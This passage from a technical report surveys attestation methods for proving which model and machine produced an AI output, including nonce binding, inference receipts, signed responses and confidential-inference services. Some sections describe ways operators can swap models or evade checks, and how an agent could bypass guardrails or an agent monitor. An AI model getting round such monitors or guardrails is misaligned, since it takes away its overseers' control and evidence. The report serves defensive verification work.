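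The same approach could narrow the gap left by the example in RTMR3. After the nonce arrives, the runtime could start a program on the GPU that hashes the weights in GPU memory, and put the result in D. Copying the weights back to the CPU for hashing would be slow. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 gigabytes a second between a CPU and one GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and at that rate 140 gigabytes would take 14 seconds. The contents of GPU memory often differ from the file, since a server may split the weights across several GPUs, merge matrices or convert them to another precision. Each layout would therefore need its own reference value. The hash would also describe the weights just after the output, and the operator might have swapped them during generation.

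### Binding the CPU report to the GPU report

The CPU and the GPU are independent protected environments, each with its own keys. One valid report from each gives the verifier evidence of an approved virtual machine and a genuine GPU, but the two could be in different buildings. The operator could attach an unprotected GPU to the approved virtual machine and keep a genuine one in another server to answer challenges. Both signatures would be correct even though the model ran on the unprotected GPU, whose memory the operator can alter.

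Using the same nonce for the CPU and GPU reports stops an operator from pairing today's CPU report with last week's GPU report. Documentation from Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines, describes an SEV-SNP report whose caller's field combines the GPU report's nonce with the fingerprint of the machine's encryption certificate. A shared nonce alone does not show that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine, because the operator can forward the nonce to a GPU anywhere.

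The encrypted connection links the virtual machine to a particular GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine negotiates a master secret with the GPU, and all the keys for transferring data and commands derive from it. If the driver checks the GPU's certificate during this negotiation, only the GPU with the matching private key can read what the driver sends. The operator may still reroute the traffic, but the genuine GPU has to do the computation. The verifier cannot observe the negotiation, so it relies on the CPU-side measurements to show that the virtual machine has an approved driver and an approved program that checks the GPU. This is why the modified driver in the forum thread matters.

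For the payment, a complete binding could work like this:

1. The runtime computes G = SHA-256(D) and sends G as the nonce to every GPU that holds part of the model.
2. Approved software in the virtual machine checks each GPU report, and checks that it came from the GPU at the other end of the encrypted connection.
3. The runtime computes SHA-512 over D and the hashes of all the GPU reports. The result is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the caller's field in a TDX quote or SEV-SNP report.
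4. The verifier recomputes both values from the reports it receives.

The GPU reports must then have been created after the verifier sent its nonce, and the CPU report after the GPU reports. If the operator leaves out one of eight GPUs, the verifier will notice only if it knows how many to expect, so the approved software should also record the number of GPUs.

Commercial services already combine the virtual machine's report with the GPU's. Intel's Trust Authority service accepts both in one workflow, and Intel explains that customers would otherwise need a separate attestation service for each manufacturer. Intel (2026) lists support for single and multiple H100 and B200 GPUs. OpenPcc uses this service. The virtual machine supplies its public key, the service combines the key with a nonce, and the hash of the two goes into the TDX report data. The client receives one signed token covering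 both processors. The token shows that the service accepted both reports together, but confirming that the GPU was attached to that virtual machine still depends on the software that collected the reports.

### The IETF's composite format

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format for this kind of evidence. EAT stands for Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed statements about a device. In their example, a program in the virtual machine called the lead attester receives the verifier's nonce and passes it to the CPU platform and every attached device. It then combines their evidence into one message and signs that message with its own key.

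Each device gets a section with its measurements, its certificates or both. SPDM allows up to 239 measurements per device and sorts them into categories such as permanent code, changeable firmware, hardware configuration and operating mode. One category is for hash-extended measurements, so a device can report an extendable record of its own. A GPU maker could in principle use this for a hash of the weights. According to the forum reply, NVIDIA's GPU measurements cover only firmware and fuses.

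The draft by Poirier and colleagues leaves several decisions to implementers. A device's own signature over its measurements is optional, and without it the verifier has to trust the lead attester's account of what the device reported. The draft also allows the lead attester to check a device itself and pass on a repackaged result. The verifier's nonce may be 8 to 64 bytes long, but the nonce in an SPDM request is always 32 bytes, so a 64-byte D would first have to be shortened by a rule that the verifier knows. Older devices that cannot attest may appear with little more than a manufacturer and model number. A verifier of AI outputs should accept only signed measurements from each GPU.

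The format can also include a report on the interface between the device and the virtual machine. The device issues this report only after locking its interface, which prevents untrusted software on the host from changing the settings until the lock is released. The report is therefore direct evidence that the connection is protected. It lists memory ranges and configuration bits, but not the memory's contents.

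The work is at an early stage. In *Call for adoption*, Smith (2026) asked the IETF's attestation working group on 28 August whether it wanted to adopt the draft. The group agreed, and by 25 September a working-group version had replaced the one by Poirier and colleagues.

### Changes in newer hardware

Gu and colleagues studied the H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, when its confidential mode did not support several GPUs together. The next generation, Blackwell, removes that restriction. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200 GPUs in a TDX virtual machine, with encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs. The evidence still has two parts, a TDX quote with the virtual machine's launch measurement and a report from the GPU. As on Hopper, data between the CPU and GPU pass through shared buffers encrypted.

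NVIDIA's documentation shows that more components can attest after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs in the Rubin generation, and the ConnectX-9 network adapter among the devices that support SPDM. A verifier could then check the switches through which a large model's intermediate results pass. These reports cover each device's firmware and configuration and add no field for weights or any other part of the model.

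### How much of the execution state the reports cover

The table below sorts the execution state by what measures it. "Measured directly" means that the hardware, or code built into it, computes the measurement. "Recorded by trusted software" means that a program computes it, so the measurement is reliable only if the program is. The entries apply to a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU.

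| Part of the state | Coverage | Where the verifier finds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware and fuses | Measured directly | GPU report |
| Virtual firmware | Measured directly | Launch measurement |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Recorded by trusted software | RTMR1 and RTMR2, or hashes inside the launch image |
| Inference code and libraries | Recorded by trusted software | A register, or the top hash of a checked disk |
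| GPU programs compiled while the server runs | Not covered | Only the compiler appears, as part of the inference code |
| Weights when loaded | Recorded by trusted software | A register, or the top hash of a checked disk |
| Weights now in GPU memory | Not covered | Nowhere, unless the runtime hashes them again |
| Adapters | Recorded by trusted software, if it logs them | A register or D |
| System prompt and decoding settings | Recorded by trusted software | The request hash in D |
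| Random-number state | Not covered, apart from a recorded seed | The request hash, if it includes the seed |
| Cached attention data | Not covered | Nowhere |
| Other requests in the batch | Not covered | Nowhere |

The boundary between the first two categories can depend on how the provider builds the image. On SEV-SNP, the provider can put the hashes of the kernel and its command line in the firmware, so that one launch measurement covers all three. Secret Network's measurement, for example, covers the firmware, the kernel, the command line, the root file system and the file that lists which programs to start. The firmware still has to compare the kernel with its hash, but the verifier checks only one value.

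Approved software could also record some of what the table lists as not covered. A runtime could hash the other requests in the batch and include the result in D, but the company could not check that hash without seeing other customers' prompts. The runtime could also hash the attention cache, but the cache changes with every token, and nobody outside the machine would have a reference value for it. The verifier therefore relies on approved code to handle these items correctly.

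Everything in the middle category therefore depends on a chain that begins with the launch measurement, and a verifier that skips one link cannot rely on any later one. OpenPcc shows how this can happen. According to its security analysis, a tampered image would fail the client's checks because the measurements cover the firmware, the kernel and the application code. But the implementation's list of checks for the virtual machine includes only one measurement, MRTD, which it describes as the firmware's digest, and no hash of the weights. If a client checked nothing more, and the firmware did not restrict which kernel could start, an operator could run a different kernel, inference program and model under the approved firmware without changing MRTD.

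## Experiments that bind an output to attested machine state

Several research groups have built prototypes that put a hash of an AI system's output, or of a series of its actions, into signed evidence. The prototypes differ mainly in how much one signature covers. The payment company wants a separate signature for each output, which also takes the most resources.

### One quote for one outcome

The experiment closest to the payment example is in Sokolov (2026), *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, and involves no AI model or security chip. Sokolov starts from a signed record of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes this record, so it would look just as valid if the operator had swapped the model. Sokolov therefore ties the outcome to a TPM quote.

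Sokolov ran the whole test on one workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3. Register 3 represented the model, but it held a labelled stand-in digest instead of the hash of a model file. He then wrote an artificial record, combined the SHA-256 hash of its outcome with a fresh nonce, and put the result in the quote's field for caller data. A small program verified the signature and the caller data, then compared the registers with values from a known good state.

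| Case | What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Answered a fresh nonce with the expected registers | Accepted, with the verdict "Attested" |
| Changed model digest | Put a different digest in register 3 | The signature is valid but the registers do not match: "Contested" |
| Replayed quote | Answered a new nonce with the quote from the good run | The nonce check fails: "Expired" |
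| Substituted outcome | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from the good run | The quote check fails, so the program rejects the outcome |

The results show that the binding prevents a valid quote from being reused for another outcome or nonce. Sokolov's first caveat is that the results do not establish that real hardware guarantees this, because whoever controls the workstation also controls the emulated TPM and its signing key.

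He lists four more limitations. The checking program is a minimal substitute for a real verifier and ignores the manufacturer's endorsements. The agent record is artificial. The match between his verdicts and the IETF's draft result formats is provisional. He tested each verdict with only one kind of failure. For example, he tested "Expired" with a replayed quote but not with a lapsed key or endorsement.

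The substitution test also covers only forgery after signing. No model ran, and no approved program controlled access to the emulated TPM, so anyone who forged the outcome before requesting the quote would have received a valid quote. Sokolov notes that a third party usually cannot verify the outcome by rerunning the model.

### A signature for every response

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested per-response attestation with a working agent. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. A developer could advertise a guardrail without running it, and users of a remote agent could not tell.

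The system uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. The enclave starts with a published guardrail and a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's input and output, and Amazon's system measures both. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each user message x, the wrapper obtains a response r and requests a signed document containing the launch measurement and Hash(x, r).

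Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks on an installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Changing a line of the guardrail changed the measurement in all 10 trials. The checks also detected a changed byte in the signed document and a changed response, in all 100 trials of each attack.

Jin and colleagues did not test replay, and their protocol has no verifier nonce. Because the hash covers the user's message, an old document does not match a new question. But if a user repeats a question, the operator might be able to reuse the old answer and document, because the checks they describe do not include the document's age. In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user reads some advice and then asks for the proof before trusting it. This is the right time to issue a challenge about an earlier output, but without a nonce the user cannot tell from the document whether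 it was signed after the request.

The evidence also doesn't cover the language model. GPT-5.1, which wrote the responses, and Llama Guard 3, which judged whether text was safe, both ran on outside servers. The signed document shows which code called these services, but the user has to decide whether to trust the services themselves.

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 detected only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can study the published guardrail and find ways around it. If the private agent can run its own commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code.

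*PAL\*M* (2026) includes the model in the evidence, using a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The requester sends the inputs and a challenge together. The virtual machine runs the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, collects the GPU's evidence, and requests a TDX quote that covers all of it.

The design also closes the check-to-use gap for large datasets stored on a disk that the operator controls. The virtual machine hashes each record as it reads it. Programs often read training data in random order, so the design combines the hashes into a total that does not depend on order. Each hash includes the record's index, which prevents the operator from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 3.

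### One quote for a whole run

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, and a hardware signature for each would multiply the overhead. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that avoids this overhead, built for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release. It runs on TDX and an H100. A planning model lists the tool calls that a prompt should require, and a monitor compares each actual call with the list and blocks any that differ.

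The system signs the record of each step with a key that it generated inside the virtual machine. At the end of the run, one hardware attestation covers that key and the complete record. To make this possible, the monitor links the steps in a chain, much as a TPM extends a register:

c_i = H(c_{i−1} || i || m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of step i. If somebody removes step 4 from a run of 20, the last value no longer matches the quote. A second hash records how the work was divided when several agents ran in parallel.

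In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. It was less effective against forbidden requests to the operating system, because a tool can make these from inside its own code, where the monitor cannot detect them. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the forbidden actions, and adding filters in the operating system kernel stopped all of them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote does not show whether anyone installed those filters. They suggest recording the filters in a TDX runtime register, but have not done so.

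The system also hashes the model's weights only once, at the start, so the weights could change afterwards, as in the RTMR3 example. Duddu and colleagues don't describe a verifier nonce. The payment company needs one, though a regulator who examines a finished test may not.

Their signing key could still make late challenges faster to answer. A signature takes about 0.1 ms, so the runtime could answer the company's nonce by signing D with this key instead of requesting a new quote. The signature would prove that somebody holding the key had signed D after the company sent its nonce. A new quote would add the current register values and protect against a thief who had copied the key and was signing elsewhere. If the quote contained only a launch measurement, the register values would add nothing, and key theft would be the main risk to weigh.

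### One attestation for many requests

In *OpenPcc*, the client checks the machine before sending a prompt. Intel's service signs the attestation token, which a gateway typically stores for five minutes, and the client can send many requests under that token. The token contains no output, so only the session key links an answer to the attested machine.

Obtaining a token took 2,032 ms once the system had warmed up and 3,305 ms from a cold start. The client's own checks took 1.53 ms. If N requests share one token, the cost of attestation per request is

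2,032/N + 1.53 ms.

At the prototype's speed of 88 text tokens a second, a single stream can produce about 206 answers of 128 tokens in five minutes, so attestation takes about 11 ms per answer. If each output has its own late challenge, N is 1 and attestation takes more than two seconds per answer, unless several outputs share a quote through a hash tree.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found a similar fixed delay with an H100 and SEV-SNP on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Attesting the CPU and GPU took two to six seconds at the start of each chat, including requests to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services.

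### Which experiments used a late nonce

| Experiment | When the challenge came | When signing took place |
|---|---|---|
| Sokolov | Not stated for the accepted quote | After the outcome, on an emulated TPM |
| Jin and colleagues | No verifier nonce | After each response |
| *PAL\*M* | With the request | After the output |
| Duddu and colleagues | No verifier nonce | Once for the plan before the run, and once for the record after it |
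| *OpenPcc* | Before the prompt | Before the prompt |
| Biderman and colleagues | Attestation request before the prompt | Before the prompt |

None of these experiments documents a complete challenge and response carried out on real hardware after the output existed. Sokolov's replay test used a new nonce after the outcome existed, but the reply was deliberately an old quote.

The missing step looks small because the virtual machine in *PAL\*M* already has the output when it requests the quote. Before that request, it could send a commitment to the output and wait for a nonce. Someone would still have to build and test this, including what happens when the operator delays or restarts the machine during the wait.

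### The cost of confidential mode

Reports of overhead often combine two delays. Confidential mode slows a model's computation even if nobody requests evidence, and producing and checking evidence takes additional time. *OpenPcc*, for example, reports a median increase of 6.73% in the time to the first token. Because the comparison is with an unprotected server, this figure includes the encryption of memory and data transfers as well as the prototype's own checks.

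Jin and colleagues report that running the guardrail and the agent in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer, and that producing the signed document took another 97.8 ms. The percentages are a poor guide to the slowdown on GPU servers, because the models ran elsewhere and the enclave's network connection caused part of the delay. Response times also varied widely, with a mean of 2.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds in one test.

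Asad and Grunseid provide better figures for current hardware. They ran the same models on the same host with confidential mode on and off, and explicitly excluded attestation from their measurements. On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, well-configured confidential inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software without their changes lost 30% to 40%.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Much of the loss comes from the CPU's commands to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer because they travel over an encrypted channel. One common inference program sends about 185 commands per decoding step, which adds roughly 2.3 ms. A CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command, avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step as one graph reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

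With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid found that this overhead matters most while the model reads the prompt. For one model on eight GPUs, with 32 requests running at once, throughput fell by 14.4% for 256-token answers but only 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Those figures come from single runs. Repeated measurements at the longer length gave more reliable figures of 2.8% and 3.6%.

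### The cost of the evidence

TPM quotes are slow. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposed anti-cheat system for Linux games, timed quotes from a TPM that runs in an Intel processor's firmware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) timed quotes from a hardware TPM and found that virtual TPMs were about ten times faster. For SEV-SNP, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found that a virtual machine produces attestation reports one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests finished after about 44 ms.

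| Evidence | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote, processor firmware | 2.10 s | *TPM-Attest* |
| TPM quote, hardware TPM | About 0.55 s | *Proof of Cloud* |
| SEV-SNP report | 4.4–4.7 ms | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* |
| Nitro document | 97.8 ms, plus 5.1 ms to check it | Jin and colleagues |
| TDX and H200 GPU, with limited checks | 1.16 s | Schambach and colleagues |
| TDX and H100 GPU, with online checks by Intel and NVIDIA | 2.03 s | *OpenPcc* |
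| TDX and H100 GPU | 3.2–4.7 ms | Duddu and colleagues |

The three results for TDX with a GPU are hard to reconcile. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production machine and had to skip Intel's check of the quote, yet their time is about 250 times as long as the slowest result from Duddu and colleagues. Duddu and colleagues say their time includes producing both the quote and the GPU evidence, but they do not explain how this can take under 5 ms, and they planned to release their code only on publication. Until somebody repeats the measurement, a designer should plan for one or two seconds. None of these studies gives a separate time for the GPU's report, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from the GPU.

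The rate of signing matters as well as the delay. With 256-token answers, the confidential server in Asad and Grunseid's test completes about 5.7 answers a second. A TPM that needs 0.55 seconds per quote can sign at most 1.8 answers a second, so the queue would keep growing under that load unless the runtime combined several outputs in one quote. SEV-SNP takes 4.4 ms per report, so it could produce about 227 reports a second.

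### The delay for a short and a long answer

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the overhead of a late challenge. Asad and Grunseid's test runs 32 requests at once, so the average time per answer is 32 times its length in tokens, divided by the server's total output in tokens per second. A 256-token answer takes 32 × 256 / 1,701 = 4.8 seconds without confidential mode and 5.6 seconds with it, because the server then produces only 1,456 tokens a second.

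The estimate for the long answer uses the repeated measurements. The lower figure for the evidence comes from Schambach and colleagues, and the higher one comes from *OpenPcc*.

| | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time without confidential mode | 4.8 s | 25.4 s |
| Added by confidential mode | 0.8 s | 0.7–0.9 s |
| Added by CPU and GPU evidence | 1.2–2.0 s | 1.2–2.0 s |
| Total added | 2.0–2.8 s | 1.9–3.0 s |
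| Increase | 41–59% | 7–12% |

Both answers take about two to three seconds longer, although the percentages differ greatly. Producing evidence adds a similar delay to each because the runtime signs a hash of the same size regardless of the text's length. The similar delay in confidential mode fits Asad and Grunseid's explanation that most of it arises while the model processes the prompt, which had the same length in both tests.

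The estimate combines measurements from different machines. The attestation tests with TDX used a single GPU, and collecting reports from eight could take longer. The estimate also leaves out the time the nonce takes to reach the machine and any wait in a signing queue.

Going by the slower measurements, every honest reply with combined CPU and GPU evidence would take longer than the example threshold of 600 ms, so the company would have to allow two or three seconds.

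A service could probably reduce the wait by collecting the GPU's report during generation, in response to the first nonce, and requesting only the CPU's report after the second. The GPU report would then be some seconds older than the output. That seems acceptable because the report covers only firmware and security settings, provided the approved software keeps the same encrypted connection to the GPU throughout. On SEV-SNP, producing the CPU's report would take about 5 ms.

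## What deployed confidential inference services let a user check

Services that already run models in trusted execution environments generally attest before the prompt. The user checks the machine once and afterwards relies on a key that the check covered. For the payment company, the arrangement would look like this:

1. Software inside the protected environment creates a key pair, and the private key never leaves.
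2. The company sends a nonce and receives a quote whose report data is a hash of the nonce and the public key.
3. The company checks the quote, then sends its request encrypted so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
4. The model writes the payment instruction. The runtime signs it with the private key, or returns it over a connection that only the holder of that key could have set up.

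The quote connects the key to approved software, and the signature connects the instruction to that key. Signing each response this way also avoids waiting for a new quote.

The key often belongs to TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) call this version "attested transport binding". Without the binding, an operator could show the user a genuine machine's quote while another machine reads the traffic. The binding breaks if a load balancer or firewall decrypts the connection, because the user's connection then uses that intermediary's key instead of the attested machine's. Spina and colleagues think this affects most real deployments. An operator can avoid the problem by forwarding the encrypted connection untouched, or by setting up a second encrypted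 channel inside the first.

TLS also lets a returning client resume an earlier session. The client gets new encryption keys but still relies on the quote from the earlier session, however old it is. Spina and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, keeping sessions resumable for no longer than the interval between attestations.

### The case for a single quote

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, illustrates the best argument for attesting only once. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple says that its servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and that code signing prevents anyone from loading such tools later. If nobody can change the software after the attestation quote, the state approved before the request was sent is still in place when the output is complete.

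A late quote would then repeat the same launch measurement, and the user would wait another second or two to learn very little. This is a strong argument against late quotes on a machine that can report only a launch measurement, although a late quote would still show that the environment exists and can sign. On a machine with runtime registers, it would also show any change that the approved software had recorded since the early quote.

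The argument assumes that the approved state lasts from the quote to the response. Keeping the host's operator out is not enough to ensure this, because an outside request that exploits a bug in the inference program could change that program without the host's help. The private key must also stay inside the environment, and the approved code must sign only what its own model has generated.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of PCC that runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. A dedicated process does the initial parsing of each request's network data, and the system recycles the shared inference software after a short time. A separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from external inputs, holds the attested keys. An intruder who took over the inference program would have limited time and could not simply copy the keys, but the hijacked program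 might still get the other virtual machine to use them. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have the full set.

### What an inference receipt contains

A user who wants to keep a signed response, or show it to an auditor, needs a standard format for it. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes one for a single request and a single response. The software in the protected environment signs the receipt, which is usually under one kilobyte. Of its 18 possible claims, these matter most here:

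| Claim | Content | What the verifier still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A hash of the model's files | That the software loaded these files and ran them |
| Request hash | A hash of the request | That the model read the same bytes |
| Response hash | A hash of the response | That the model generated it from this request |
| Nonce (optional) | The verifier's random number | That it matches the number sent, and when the verifier sent it |
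| Attestation document hash | A hash of the quote | That the quote is genuine, covers the receipt key and is recent enough |
| Measurements | A copy of the machine's registers | That the copy matches the quote and the values are acceptable |

The model hash identifies the stored files, not the weights in GPU memory, so a server that quantizes the weights while loading them could still issue a receipt with the hash of the full-precision files. Like the RTMR3 hash in the earlier example, the model hash is only as reliable as the software that records it.

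The company can recompute the request and response hashes from its own copies. However, the service chooses which bytes to hash, and these may differ from the processed text that the model read or wrote. Tsyrulnikov also warns that the two hashes do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. A runtime that accepts finished text from another program could produce a valid receipt for it.

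The verifier must supply the nonce used to check freshness. Without it, the verifier has only a timestamp from the service's own clock and a unique number for spotting duplicates, and a compromised service could sign receipts in advance. Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, runs a demonstration gateway that accepts the client's nonce in a request header, so the nonce arrives before the output exists.

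The link to the platform evidence is the weakest part for the payment company. Services typically obtain the quote when the software starts, so a receipt for today's payment could refer to a nine-day-old quote. The receipt would show that a key from an attested environment signed these claims, but not that the environment was still in the attested state when the model wrote the instruction.

### What the receipt leaves to the verifier

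Checking the receipt's signature and format establishes only that somebody with the key signed a well-formed receipt. To connect it to a protected environment, the verifier also has to:

- obtain the quote and check it by the manufacturer's procedure
- confirm that the quote covers the key that signed the receipt
- compare every register in the receipt with the quote
- compare the registers with reference values, and reject debug mode and outdated firmware
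- check a nonce or look for duplicate receipts.

On Intel TDX, the receipt must contain the launch measurement, RTMR0, and RTMR1, but RTMR2 and RTMR3 are optional, even though they can hold the measurements that identify the application. If a verifier compares only the registers it receives, a service can leave these two out and still pass. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires a verifier to reject any receipt that lacks a register its policy needs.

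The receipt also covers only the CPU side of the machine. A service with an NVIDIA GPU can issue a receipt, but must not present it as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

The format could probably support a late challenge. In Tsyrulnikov's construction for TDX, the report data combines the receipt key with a session nonce, and if the receipt also contains a nonce, the two nonces must match. Suppose the company sends a nonce, N2, only after it has the output commitment. The runtime then needs a new quote containing N2 before it can issue a valid receipt containing N2. Since the receipt includes the hashes of that quote and of the response, it must have been signed after both existed. The rules don't appear to forbid this, but Tsyrulnikov considers evidence tied to the time of a single inference outside the scope of this version, and nobody has reported testing such an exchange.

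AIR is an individual's proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. Tsyrulnikov posted the latest revision, 02, on 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027. Cyntrisec's reference software issued receipts on three platforms in February 2026, but it performs the complete check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On TDX, its receipts refer to a quote generated at boot, and a separate attestation covers the key. Under the draft's rules, such a receipt does not count as proof that a protected environment produced the response.

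### Signed responses without protected hardware

A provider can also sign responses with an ordinary key. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension for existing model APIs in which the provider signs a statement linking the request the client sent to the response it received. The client can include a nonce with the request and mark the attestation as required. A service that cannot provide a required attestation should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

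The client specifies which parts of the request the signature must cover. It can include fields it left empty, so that software between the client and the model cannot fill them in undetected. If trusted software rewrites the prompt or filters the answer, it signs a record of the change.

For streamed answers, the signature covers a hash chain. If r is the hash of the request, e is the hash of the request as actually executed (equal to r if nothing changed it), and H_i is the hash of the i-th piece of the answer, then

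chain_0 = hash(r || e) and chain_i = hash(chain_{i−1} || H_i),

leaving out some fixed labels. As in the earlier chains, the last value changes if any piece does. The client can also tell a finished answer from one that somebody cut short.

If the official provider adopted this, it would help against the unofficial resellers described earlier, because a reseller who substituted a cheaper model could not produce the provider's signature for the answer. It would help much less against the provider itself. Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights or hardware the provider used, or that there was no hidden prompt, and that a dishonest provider can sign a false claim. The company would still have lasting evidence that the provider returned this text for this request. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally with simulated components, but has not deployed it as a service.

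### Phala and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Phala sells access to models through a gateway that runs in a TDX virtual machine. Its developer documentation page *Attestation report* describes a request that any client can make with a nonce it chooses. In Apple's system, the user's device does the checking.

| | Phala | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| When attestation happens | Whenever a client asks for it | Before the device sends any data |
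| Who chooses the nonce | The client (32 random bytes) | Not stated in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* |
| How long the evidence stays valid | The keys have an expiry date; the client sets its own limit for the quote | Not stated in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* |
| Fresh evidence after a response | Available, but about the gateway | Not described in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* |

Phala's quote contains a value computed from the nonce and the gateway's public keys, which include keys for signing receipts, encryption and TLS. Each response has its own signed receipt. The keys in the documentation's example expire on 21 November 2026. That date limits how long a client may trust the keys, but does not show how old a measurement is.

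The payment company could use this service for something close to a late challenge. After receiving the payment instruction and its receipt, it would send a new nonce and obtain a new quote. It would check that the quote covers the key that signed the receipt, then replay the log for RTMR3 to confirm that the gateway started with an approved configuration. Phala advises users who want to accept only reviewed releases to get the list of approved configurations from an independent source, because the repository and version named in the report are unverified information supplied by the gateway itself.

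The new quote would not contain the output, so the link between the two would depend on the receipt. Putting a hash of the output in the nonce would not help, because the gateway signs any nonce it receives.

A larger gap is that the quote describes only the gateway, not the machine that ran the model. In Phala's example, the gateway is an "aggregator" that passes requests on to models elsewhere. Earlier versions of this request returned the model's attestation, but that evidence is now in the receipt and in a record of the session between the gateway and the model's server. A new nonce from the company therefore produces new evidence only about the gateway. The example also names an outside key-management service as the holder of the keys. If that service gives the same keys to several gateways, the new quote might come from a different machine than the one that signed the receipt.

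Apple gives the user less to do. According to a passage from its announcement posted on ComputerBase, a device sends data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The user never sees an attestation quote and relies on the device to reject a bad one. That makes sense for a phone, since its owner is unlikely to check certificates before asking a question. But Apple makes the device, approves the server software and operates the service, so the user needs some assurance from outside the company.

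A late challenge might also conflict with Apple's privacy rules. *Private Cloud Compute* requires the server to keep none of the user's personal data after returning the response. To answer a later challenge, the runtime would have to keep a salted commitment, and even that might count as data about the user. To avoid this, the exchange would have to finish before the response left the server.

### Outside checks on Apple's service

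Apple publishes the software its servers run, so outsiders can look for code that would break the company's promises. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a virtual research lab and some source code, including CloudAttestation, which checks the servers' attestations. This helps only if someone competent inspects the software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards for reporting flaws.

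Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the PCC provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026, against criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. It is part of a SOC 3 report, the public version of an audit in which an accounting firm examines a company's claims about its own controls. The audit period probably ended before the preview of the Google Cloud version began.

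An audit of this kind can examine how a company manages its machines, which a verifier cannot learn from a signature. But it covers a year of procedures and gives no evidence about the state of a server when it produced a particular answer.

### The case for repeated checks

Spina and colleagues argue that checking a system only at startup is not enough, because it may load unauthorised code later. Their framework comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Paul Rowe, whose theorem about the order of measurements appeared earlier, is a co-author.

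The framework divides evidence into three layers: platform (the hardware and firmware), image (the installed software), and runtime (what happens after launch). By default, software repeats the runtime checks every 60 seconds. It hashes important kernel tables and compares the hashes with values from boot, lists the loaded kernel modules, and watches for unexpected programs and network connections. If a machine stops reporting for two intervals, the system treats it as having failed.

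This measures the system at runtime, which a second TDX quote alone would not do. But the checks are 60 seconds apart, and if their timing is unrelated to the request, there is only a 20% chance that one takes place during the 12 seconds in the payment example. If none does, a temporary change during the generation can go unnoticed.

More frequent checks would not necessarily catch a swapped model either. In the framework, software verifies the weights as it decrypts them at loading, because hashing more than 100 gigabytes at boot would take too long. The checks that run every minute cover the kernel and program behaviour, and switching to another model already in memory might change neither. Spina and colleagues note that evidence about GPU memory access depends on features that manufacturers have not yet standardised. They also acknowledge that hashing kernel tables misses some ways of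 redirecting kernel functions, and that an attacker who keeps to the expected behaviour will not trigger an alarm.

The framework also gives the verifier a signed verdict instead of the raw measurements. A component inside the protected environment, or closely attached to it, compares the measurements with the reference values and publishes the verdict. This keeps private details inside and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel data every minute, but the company would have to trust the component's comparison as well as the measurements. A designer could reduce that risk by running the component at a more privileged level than the rest of the virtual machine, which AMD SEV-SNP allows.

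On-demand attestation is the most useful feature for a late challenge because it lets an authorised party request a check without waiting for the next interval. If the payment company had that authority, it could receive the output commitment, request a check, and get a verdict based on new kernel measurements. The company can include a nonce in a status query, and the signed reply repeats it. The framework's signed status message contains the machine's identity, the verdict, a counter and the time, but has no field for an output. The company would still need a separate receipt, signed with a key from the same machine, to connect the verdict to the payment instruction.

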